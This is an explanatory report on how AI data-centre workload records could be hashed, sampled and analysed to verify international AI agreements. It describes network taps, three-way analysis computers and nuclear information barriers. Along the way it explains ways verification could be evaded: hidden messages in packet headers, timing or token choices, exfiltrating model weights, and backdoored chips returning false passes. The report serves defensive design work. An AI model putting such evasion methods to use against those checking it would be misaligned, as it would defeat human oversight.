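# How secret AI workload records can be analysed under agreed limits, and who may combine them

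## What AI workload records are and why operators keep them secret

An AI workload is a computing job, such as training a model or answering users' requests with one. Workload records are the stored evidence of such jobs: data that passed along a data centre's cables, readings of the power its chips drew, logs from the chips, and the owner's own account of what ran. Governments and auditors would need records like these to check many of the rules that researchers have proposed for AI. For example, a treaty might limit the number of calculations used to train a model, or a law might require developers to test, before releasing a model widely, whether it could help people build weapons. In both cases, someone outside the data centre has to find out what its chips did. The best evidence of that contains the model, the code that trained it, and the words customers typed, which are what the owner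 most wants to keep private.

The operator runs the hardware and must show that it follows the rules, and the verifier checks that it does. Research papers usually call the operator the "prover", a term that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security. An operator can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a government agency or an outside body. Nuclear arms control has had both sorts of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

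Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a treaty between two states can make each of them both operator and verifier. Each government then wants to see much of the other's computing and reveal very little of its own. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, plans for the worst case on both sides. In that case, the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal the operator's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

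States and companies both have reasons to keep their records secret, even without theft on that scale. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their lead.

### The kinds of record

Most proposals rely on some mix of the following.

| Record | What a verifier can learn from it | What a leak could expose |
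|---|---|---|
| Traffic at the edge of the data centre | Which requests came in and which answers went out | Customers' prompts and answers, staff logins, other tenants' data |
| Traffic between chips | Which calculations the chips shared | Intermediate results of the model and the programs running on the chips |
| Power and other physical readings | Roughly how much computing took place, and when | How busy the site is |
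| Chip logs and memory snapshots | What each chip was running | Weights, code and data in the chip's memory |
| Declarations | What the operator claims to have run | Weights, training code, training data, figures on hardware use |
| Stored prompts and training data | Whether the content itself obeys a rule | Personal data, business secrets, the make-up of the training data |

To record traffic, a verifier needs a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that taps be placed on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. In their main layout, the tap sits just behind the point where incoming traffic is decrypted, so customers' prompts pass through it in readable form. The tap cannot separate the relevant traffic from the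 rest, because a user's request arrives in the same stream as engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and other tenants' traffic. A record made to check one company's model therefore also covers unrelated people.

Taps on the links between chips would yield more detail but cost more, because those links carry far more data. Cankaya notes that the arrays of numbers on them mean little without a list of the text the model was processing at the time. Baker and colleagues consider it an open research problem to show from this traffic that a group of chips ran only the workload its operator claimed.

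Power readings reveal the least about a workload, which makes them easier for operators to accept but less useful to a verifier. A verifier could use power meters to estimate how much computing a site did and compare the total with what the operator declared, but Baker and colleagues warn that small jobs could go undetected within the margin of error. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power use alone would distinguish one kind of workload from another if a well-funded state were disguising its activity. They are more hopeful about capping bandwidth. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but an outside link that can carry text answers and is too slow for the data that chips must exchange when many such groups train a model together. Inspectors would need to enter the building but not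 to see any code.

Cankaya thinks such coarse evidence is not enough. A verifier can learn little from the number of calculations that went into a model, or the share of chips used for training rather than answering users, about whether an operator is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The disagreement is mostly about which rules a treaty would contain. Checking a ban on certain uses requires the prompts and answers themselves, while checking a limit on very large training runs might need only coarse records, which operators could hand over with less worry.

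Baker and colleagues think chip logs could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but only if both sides trust the chips that write them. Declarations come from the party under suspicion, but they still help a verifier work out what to check. Cankaya proposes that the operator keep a "manifest", a list that links each stretch of captured traffic to a named item, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier does not have to trust the list, because the later analysis can compare it with the traffic.

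### Two questions about a data centre

Baker and colleagues separate two things that a verifier has to establish: that the declared workloads are true and permitted, and that the operator has left nothing out. Take a company that declares that 10,000 of its chips spent March training a certain model. The verifier has to ask four things:

- Did the chips really train that model, in the way the company described?
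- Does the model comply with the rules? An honest declaration can still describe a violation, for instance training data that includes banned biological sequences.
- Did the same chips do anything else on a large scale in March?
- Does the company have other chips, in another building or in an unlisted part of this one?

An operator who wants to cheat will look for the question on which it is least likely to be caught, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest answer. For example, perfect checks on the declared training run would not detect violations in a second building. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could also spread small violations over several of the four questions.

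Workload records are relevant to the first three questions. On the third, taps at the edge of a site provide indirect evidence. They cannot stop a secret job from running, but its results must leave the building to be useful, and if they leave through a tapped cable, they create traffic that no declared workload explains. Cankaya and colleagues aim to make that kind of smuggling infeasible, and they assume that guards and sensors keep the operator from using any other way out.

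Records from known data centres contain no information about unknown ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous work came to need fewer chips. It cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large and visible sites, so a determined search would find more. According to the paper, satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

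An operator also has to reveal more sensitive information to show that it used its chips properly than to show that it hid none. To show that it hid none, it declares which chips it owns and where they are. To show proper use, it declares what it ran, which in the scheme of Baker and colleagues includes model weights, training code, and training and usage data. A rival who copied the weights would have the model and much of its economic benefit, and perhaps in time a strategic advantage. A list of chip locations is much less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger.

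### How to fix a record without showing it

Operators would therefore keep their records, and verifiers would worry that operators might rewrite them. Most of the designs address this with a hash, a short string of characters computed by a standard procedure from a file of any length. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives a string that begins 185f8db3. No publicly known practical method can recover an unknown file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash.

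Suppose the verifier receives the hash of Monday's log on Monday evening, and nothing else. On Friday it asks for the log to be examined. If the operator has changed so much as a comma in the meantime, the log will no longer give Monday's hash. Cryptographers call such a string a commitment, since it binds the operator to one version of the record while keeping the content hidden. (For a record as short as "hello" the hiding would fail, because anyone could hash every word in the dictionary and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it.)

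An operator can commit to a false log and later produce the same log, so a commitment doesn't prove that a record is true. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want the tap on the cable to compute the hashes from the traffic itself. Because the tap is the verifier's device, the operator might worry that it will leak secrets along with the hashes, so the operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to check.

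Cankaya's working paper describes how one user's request would be recorded and checked. The tap captures the request as part of the passing traffic and sends out a hash, which both parties store, while the operator keeps the readable data. Later, the verifier picks a random sample of the stored hashes and demands the records behind them. The operator feeds those records into the analysis computer, a separate and closely guarded machine on its own premises. (Harack and colleagues would put the machine in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.) Software on the machine checks that the records match their hashes, reruns the declared job to see whether it gives the same answer, and tests the job against the agreed rules. It then produces a verdict in a form that both sides settled beforehand. If the checks find no problems, Cankaya would release only the hashes of the records that passed.

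### Where such checks stand today

Nobody has built that path in full, and no known AI treaty uses it. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that treaties might have to cover even military and intelligence uses of AI, which makes their outlook more hopeful than it may sound. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further testing.

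Diplomacy has not led to inspections either. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the US Treasury secretary, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). That same week Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

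Domestic uses may come sooner. China, the European Union and California already have binding rules on AI, and Scher and Thiergart expect many of the tools they describe for treaties to suit national regulation too. Where companies already file reports, a regulator could use these tools to check that the reports are true. Baker and colleagues suggest that the tools could also help with export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, which affects harmless buyers as well as military ones. If it could check how a foreign buyer used the chips, it might allow more sales and still protect its security.

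Companies have their own reasons to want trustworthy evidence about AI systems. At a May 2026 workshop hosted by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce such evidence. The organisers' account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), lists confidential third-party evaluations and assurance for business customers among the settings where it is needed. According to Harack, for example, an auditor could examine training data and weights, whereas today it can usually only question a finished model. A customer could also confirm which model was answering.

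Part of this already works on a small scale. The nonprofit OpenMined ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic. The parties inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other the data. All of them wanted the exercise to succeed, and none had a forbidden workload to hide. Harack believes the same approach, which relies on security features in commercial chips, is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not count on it to keep a state's secrets from the United States or China.

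## How records are fixed, stored and called up for analysis

Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot to summarise a contract. After decryption, the request passes through a network tap, which Cankaya and colleagues call a Secure Gateway Device, on its way to the chips. The answer goes out by the same route. The gateway fingerprints the traffic and also rewrites the parts in which someone could hide a message.

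### At the cable

Data travels along a cable in packets. A packet has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which hold details such as addresses and sequence numbers. Computers can choose some header values freely, so they can use them as a code. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a "port" number for it. If 5000 means zero and 5001 means one, every connection carries a secret bit, and 1,000 connections a second carry about 10 megabytes a day. The lengths of the gaps between packets can also serve as a code.

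The gateway therefore overwrites the free header values with random numbers, keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer, and sends packets on at fixed intervals. Whoever supplied the random numbers could hide messages in them too, so the operator and the verifier produce them together. Each side's device first sends a hash that commits it to its number, then reveals the number. The gateway uses a combination of the two numbers, which neither side can control. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand so that packets do not have to wait.

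The gateway also hashes the payloads. It cannot detect where one customer's answer ends and the next begins, so it hashes a fixed number of packets at a time. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word) of an answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, a single hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash later, the operator needs both requests, both answers and a record of where in the second answer the hash ended.

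The two sides have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Hashing every packet separately lets the verifier check very small pieces, but both sides must then store an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for each month takes almost no storage, but checking it means recomputing a month of work.

Hashing very small groups of packets together would also let the verifier guess their content, as with any short record. A language model typically picks each token from about 200,000 options. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet, or hashing about 100 packets together, to make guessing infeasible.

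The hashes leave the gateway on their own optical fibre, which runs through a splitter, a piece of fused glass that divides the light into two copies. One copy goes to the verifier and the other to the operator, who compares it with its own recomputed hashes. The splitter has no circuits that could hide another function, and Cankaya notes that both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

A dishonest tap could still hide a message in the timing of correct hashes. The operator therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which evens out the timing, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered them. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could also carry a message, so each side records the arrival times itself.

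One large gap remains in the wording of the answers. A model can often answer the same question in several ways, and an operator could encode a secret in the choice between them. Rerunning the job on the analysis computer (re-execution) would expose most such choices, but the comparison has to tolerate small differences between machines. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For a site with 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the cheater controls every answer. It is still far larger than any other leak they expect through the gateway, and closing the gap depends on making re-execution more exact.

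Data could also bypass the gateway, for instance by radio or as a signal on the power line, so the scheme also relies on guards and sensors. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute states that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

### Who holds what

After the customer receives the answer, the verifier keeps a hash. The operator keeps the readable data, any keys needed to decrypt it, and the manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic contained. Cankaya suggests keeping the manifest in two versions. The private version can include the tokens and numerical traces of the computation, and would go only to the analysis computer. The public version, which the operator may choose to give the verifier, labels each range of hashes, for example as "prompt completion"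 or "file download". These labels let the verifier ask specifically for chatbot answers instead of challenging long stretches of traffic and hoping that they contain whole files.

However, an operator might label a forbidden job as a routine file transfer to avoid a challenge, and the analysis computer can detect a false label only if someone challenges the record. The verifier would therefore still need to draw some of its challenges from all the hashes, regardless of their labels.

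The verifier gets only hashes because it might try to steal the operator's secrets, and Cankaya does not want confidential data to leave the site even in encrypted form. Hashes also take up much less space than the traffic itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from a site with 100,000 chips could fill 1,260 petabytes, while one hash per packet would fill 200 petabytes and one hash per larger group of packets would fill far less.

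The same suspicion explains why the tap only captures evidence and a separate machine judges it. The tap sits on a live cable, has to keep pace with the traffic and handles everyone's data in readable form. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to be so simple that nobody can reprogram them and both sides can see what they do. Deciding whether an answer was part of a banned influence campaign takes complicated software, which is easier to attack and which people will want to change as the rules change. On a separate machine, that software can run slowly, process only a small sample of the records, and be updated without anyone touching the taps.

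If the records still exist, the verifier can also examine old ones with new software, so a cheating operator has to evade tests that nobody has written yet.

### How many records to check

The verifier sends the hashes it wants to challenge to the analysis computer over a one-way link. The operator must supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries, and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the software version and the number of requests the chips were processing together. If the operator cannot produce a record that matches a hash, it fails the challenge.

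The verifier does not need to check many records to find widespread cheating. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *n* of them at random. Each challenge has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

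If one record in a thousand is false, *p* is 0.001. With 3,200 challenges, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The formula does not include the total number of records, so the same 3,200 challenges would be enough for a site that handles a million requests a day or one that handles ten billion.

The following figures come from Cankaya.

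| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The formula limits the share of records that are false, but a small share can still be a large number of records. Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million. Random checks would probably miss an operator who needed only 1,000 forbidden answers a day. If each record held one request, 3,200 daily challenges would have about a 0.02% chance of finding one of those answers on a given day, and about a 7% chance over a year. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a secret training run or a mass deployment than at catching a small team asking a few dangerous questions.

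The result also assumes that the choice is truly random, so that the operator can neither predict nor influence it, and that the check detects every false record it examines. If it detected only half of them, 3,200 challenges would have about an 80% chance of catching a 0.1% rate of cheating, and the verifier would need twice as many to get back to 96%. If some kind of forgery always passed the check, no number of challenges would detect it.

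Cankaya argues that even modest odds of detection can deter a government that wants to be seen as keeping its word, because it would have to avoid detection every time. In a note to the online version of the paper, Cankaya adds that the penalty must also come soon enough to matter. An audit that exposes a secret training run two years later may be of little use if the model has already given the cheater an advantage.

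### How long to keep the data

Challenges work only while the operator still has the records, so someone must store the words that customers typed. These may include medical histories or, if the rules cover governments, classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that storing such data creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection rules. Customers may also not want their data stored. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, offer some customers "zero data retention", which means the company does not keep their data. The company therefore could not produce those customers' records if challenged.

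Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the problem, which an agreement could combine. The simplest is to delete records quickly, perhaps after a few days if the checks have found nothing wrong. For comparison, the strictest tier of a US government rule required civilian agencies to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours, until the White House budget office withdrew the rule in May 2026. Quick deletion protects customers, but the verifier can no longer examine old records with new software and has only a few days to choose its challenges.

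Another option is to encrypt the records and keep them in a guarded building or in the data owner's country. This could ease worries about foreign access, but it would not satisfy a customer who had asked for no data to be kept.

The owners could also store the data themselves and submit it on request. For instance, a hospital that uses a chatbot would keep its own log, and the AI company could delete its copy. This is probably the easiest option to reconcile with a promise of zero retention. It would suit large organisations better than individuals. However, if the hospital lost its log, the AI company would fail a challenge through no fault of its own.

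Baker and colleagues consider an exemption for people and firms with little data. These customers would only have to confirm that their use followed the rules, and the verifier would check the identities of a few of them to make sure they were small. An operator would need help from an impractical number of customers to hide a large violation this way. However, a small customer might not notice if the operator used a somewhat smaller model than the one it had declared. The operator could then use the saved computing power for something else.

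The last option is to store only a random sample of records. If the operator drew the sample, for instance by keeping every record whose hash fell within a certain range, it could control which records were kept by making tiny changes to them until their hashes fell inside or outside that range. Baker and colleagues think it more practical for the verifier to choose from the list of hashes without seeing the records' content.

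That idea would fit well with a tap. Every night, the verifier could pick 3,200 of the day's hashes, and the operator could keep the matching records for years and delete the rest. The verifier should wait until the day is over, because Baker and colleagues warn that an operator who learned the choices before then might adjust its later work to manipulate the sample. This would preserve some records for better software to analyse in future, without storing most customers' records for long. It would still break a promise of zero retention, since the operator would have to hold every record until the verifier had chosen.

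Storage cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month would add on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running the model. They assume a $90 two-terabyte drive that lasts a year, and a model with 70 billion parameters running on rented H100 chips.

But their calculation counts only two bytes per token. When a chatbot streams its answer, each token can travel in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, which the gateway also hashes. Storing all of that would cost about a hundred times as much, or roughly 2% on the same assumptions. The operator could avoid most of this cost by sending several tokens per packet, compressing the data, or storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrappers when needed. Even without these measures, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of storage for 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than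 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because financial rules require precise evidence of who traded when. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing at high speed. In both cases, one party controls the equipment and trusts it. The Secure Gateway Device has to work for two parties who trust neither each other nor each other's chips, and no one has built a complete one. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, and expect a site with 100,000 chips to send out roughly 8,000 times as much.

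The best evidence on speed comes from *Network Traffic Hashing*, which reports laboratory tests by the hardware firm Amodo Design. The firm sent artificial traffic over a cable at up to 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for links between racks in AI data centres, and a server with a 32-core processor hashed each packet as it arrived. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less, because each packet takes some fixed work whatever its size. A specialised network processor, which would have been cheaper, reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

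These results don't apply directly to the gateway. The methods that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key. The gateway's design requires the operator to recompute every hash, so the operator would need the key too. These methods are not designed to stop someone who has the key from constructing two records with the same hash. BLAKE3, the only method tested that needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Amodo Design hashed packets one at a time, but BLAKE3 works best on large pieces of data, so hashing many packets together, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, might solve the problem.

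Amodo Design doubts that anyone would accept a whole server on every link if a scheme covered 10,000 links or more, which might happen if taps also monitored traffic between chips. Far fewer links carry traffic in and out of a site. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips exchanges about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world when it serves a chatbot. Two of the links that Amodo Design tested could carry that traffic.

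Cankaya calculates that the parts for the edge taps would cost about $885,000, even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier. That is around 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The figure excludes engineers, guards and shielding. Taps on the fastest links between chips would cost more, an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost, and could record only random samples.

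Both cost estimates assume taps built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Amodo Design plans to test a basic version but had not done so when it published its results. The firm considers exactly what to hash the most important open question, because the operator must be able to reproduce the same bytes months later.

Other basic gaps remain. The cost estimates depend on the make-up of the traffic entering and leaving AI data centres, which Cankaya lists as an unknown. Nobody has yet built the header-scrubbing function into fixed circuits, and specialists still need to attack the arrangement of mutually checking devices to look for weaknesses. Amodo Design has graded most of the engineering work needed for taps and re-execution as not started or not on track, according to the notes accompanying *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing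 tap.

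## An analysis computer guarded by both sides

When the verifier challenges a record, the operator has to give the analysis computer readable data, including customers' prompts and sometimes the model's weights. A verifier that controlled the computer could steal this data, while an operator that controlled it could make it pass every record regardless of content. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a very similar problem since the 1980s.

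### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads. An inspector sees 100 sealed containers and wants to confirm that each one holds a real warhead. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and a detector can sort these by energy into a spectrum that identifies the material. But a detailed spectrum can reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

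An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that hides a measurement and releases only a simple result. MacArthur (2001), which describes a system at Los Alamos National Laboratory, required the barrier to protect the classified measurement and to give inspectors confidence that the displayed result reflected a measurement they could not see.

To produce the result, the machine can either compare the spectrum with a stored template from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, or check for general attributes, such as the presence of plutonium, its isotopes and its mass. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017) surveys such attributes.

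One of the first barriers was CIVET, proposed at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York by Sastre (1988) in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a later prototype, which connected a gamma-ray detector to a single custom-made circuit board and showed the inspector only "go" or "no-go".

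The designers kept the board simple so that both sides could examine it. It used a basic processor whose complete layout was open to inspection, and it had no operating system. All of its memory sat on four removable cards:

- The first held the program, which both sides had agreed on.
- The second came from the inspecting side and held a check code for every word of the program. If a word did not match its code, the processor stopped.
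- The third held the template. The host country controlled this card, but reading it also required data from the inspectors' card.
- The fourth was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off.

The two sides could compile the program separately and compare the results byte by byte. For the remaining chips, Vanier and colleagues suggested picking several at random from a large batch, installing one, and taking the others apart to look for hidden functions.

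Experts from a Russian state institute then studied the design for weaknesses. They worried about memory chips disguised as ordinary components, hidden transmitters, and radiation sources aimed at the detector through a wall or floor. They also worried that software could give a false result when it detected a secret trigger, such as a radioactive label on the object. Their precautions included special clothing, metal detectors, and checks of people's glasses and hearing aids. They noted that hidden circuits in the computer might be a weak point and needed more work.

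Sandia National Laboratories developed a second system, TRIS, between 1999 and 2001. It reduces the spectrum to 16 numbers and compares them with a template. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* explains that one half of the machine (the "red side") handles the secrets, and the other half (the "black side") passes only non-sensitive messages to the inspector.

These ideas have been built and tested. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET checked warheads and warhead components in exercises for the US Energy and Defense Departments. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, Russian visitors to a test of another American system chose a plutonium sample for a repeat measurement and saw a security function that shuts the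 system down if anyone tries to breach the barrier.

The exercises showed that a machine could measure a secret object and release only a simple result. They could not rule out that someone had hidden something in the electronics, a doubt that has persisted. Weber, Strother and colleagues, in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, found that the first TRIS had one key instrument outside its protected case, and that one of its chips held data that software could not authenticate. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and easier authentication was still a goal for the third. Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, describes the crux of the issue as the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that can be authenticated.

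*Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) argues that any system that records the spectrum might leak it, even behind a barrier. Some researchers therefore try to mask the secret before it reaches the electronics. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with stand-ins for real and fake warheads. A foil containing unknown amounts of the warhead's materials altered the signal, so the inspector could compare two objects without learning what either contained. The nearest equivalent for AI records would be a cryptographic proof, which shows that a check gave the correct result without revealing the data.

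### Why neither side can trust the other's chips

An analysis computer for AI is much harder to inspect than CIVET, which ran one fixed program on a simple processor. The AI version has to rerun large models and accept new tests as the rules change. It therefore needs fast chips with tens of billions of transistors, which only a few companies can make.

Suppose a Chinese verifier wants to use American chips to examine an American company's records. The chips' designer could have added a circuit that reports a match whenever a secret number appears in the data. If the chips were Chinese, the American company would worry about a circuit that stores its model weights and sends them out later.

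Either side could take a chip apart, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the official design. Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The inspection destroys the chip, so it can only provide evidence about others from the same batch. Even a perfect match would not rule out a hidden function, because the official design could itself contain one.

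The microscope might also miss sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding circuits or changing its layout. They changed only the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

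Many companies contribute to one AI server. Scher and Thiergart name Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel as examples, and both sides would need confidence that none of them had introduced a weakness. Processors with openly published designs exist, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think that building a computer both sides trust might take years of joint work, but they also suggest that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure. Two designs follow that approach. They allow for some chips being compromised and try to control what those chips receive and send out.

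### The trusted cluster

In the first design, from Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies, protects and runs the chips because its main fear is a false result. The operator is most worried about theft, so it controls the surrounding room and every way out.

Suppose a foreign verifier wants to check an AI company's records. The verifier buys servers from suppliers it trusts, and its own staff install and run them in an inner room. The company, or someone it trusts, manages an outer room around it, decides which cables may pass through the walls, and may enclose the whole area in metal to block radio signals.

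The company then sends in the records, and the verifier's staff run the agreed tests. The company's representatives supervise them and check that the screens show only what they should. When the staff leave, guards check that they aren't carrying any storage devices. The result goes out in a message through a channel that the company monitors, so the company can limit the message's size. If the company knows the tests in advance, it may also be able to work out the results itself and check that the message contains nothing else.

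Under this arrangement, the company does not need to know what is inside the verifier's chips. A chip could copy the model weights into hidden memory, but the copy would be useless unless it left the building.

The company has to rely on its guards, whom the verifier might bribe. As Baker and colleagues point out, a company already accepts this risk in its own data centres. But those data centres do not normally contain a rival's staff and computers, so the risk is probably greater here.

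The verifier has a different problem. Different kinds of chip can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so it may want to rerun jobs on the same kind of chip that the operator used. If those chips came from the operator's country, they might contain a hidden function that helps the operator cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this danger:

- The operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's own chips, and the verifier could compare the results.
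- The verifier could calculate how the operator's chips should perform and compare this with physical measurements.
- The verifier could imitate the operator's chips in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so a calculation that normally costs one cent would cost $100. It would only be practical for very small samples.
- The verifier could surround the untrusted AI chips with ordinary processors and network chips from suppliers it trusts.

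The result itself could still leak information. If the verifier's machine is allowed to list ten suspicious records, it could put them in any of about 3.6 million orders, and its choice of order could carry about 21 bits of stolen information. The operator could prevent this by fixing the order beforehand, but the choice of records could also carry a message. To be sure that the list matches what the tests found, the operator would have to run the same tests on a machine it trusts.

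### Three machines that must agree

Cankaya's design includes such a second machine and adds a third. The operator trusts one machine, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each machine is a small cluster of computers with its own suppliers, hardware and software. All three are in the operator's data centre and connect to outside networks only through a few controlled links.

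A check would work like this:

1. Optical splitters copy the verifier's challenge and the operator's records, so that all three machines receive the same inputs.
2. Each machine carries out the full check separately, from matching the hashes to applying the agreed tests.
3. More splitters copy the results so that the machines can compare them. If the results differ, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.
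4. If the results match, the operator's equipment removes any hidden signals from the message, and a final splitter gives each side a copy.

Neither side has to trust the other's machine. The verifier's machine can release only a message that the operator's machine has also produced, and a false "pass" from the operator's machine would not match the verifier's result. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build fast processors that two rival states could both trust.

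The incoming link must carry data in one direction only, so that none of the machines can send secrets back along the fibre that brings in the verifier's challenges. The link has a laser but no light sensor at the verifier's end, and a sensor but no laser at the other end. An optical isolator between them lets light through only towards the sensor. The operator also puts splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for light travelling backwards.

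Like splitters, isolators contain no processors, so both sides can inspect them fairly easily. Some inspections might destroy the part, so Cankaya wants the parts to be easy to swap. Either side could then demand one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

The outgoing link works much like the one that carries hashes from the network tap. The operator's equipment removes any message hidden in the timing, and a splitter lets the verifier's machine check that nobody has changed a "fail" into a "pass". The equipment also converts the light into electrical signals and sends out new light, because a compromised machine could hide a message in the colour of the original light.

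### A simple checker and a fast processor

Each of the three machines still has to rerun large AI jobs, and the verifier may have no fast chips it fully trusts. Cankaya therefore proposes dividing each machine into two parts.

One part is a checker, which its owner has to trust. It does small tasks such as comparing numbers, reading file headers, and confirming that both sides have signed a program before it runs. Its logic could be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works correctly. The other part is a fast processor, such as a commercial AI chip, which nobody has to trust.

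Suppose the operator claims that a certain model wrote a certain answer, and supplies an array of numbers the model computed while writing it. The checker gives the fast processor the model and the text, but not the array. The processor redoes the calculation and returns its own array, which the checker compares with the operator's. If a sabotaged processor knew the expected numbers, it could return them without doing the calculation. Cankaya argues that without them, it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

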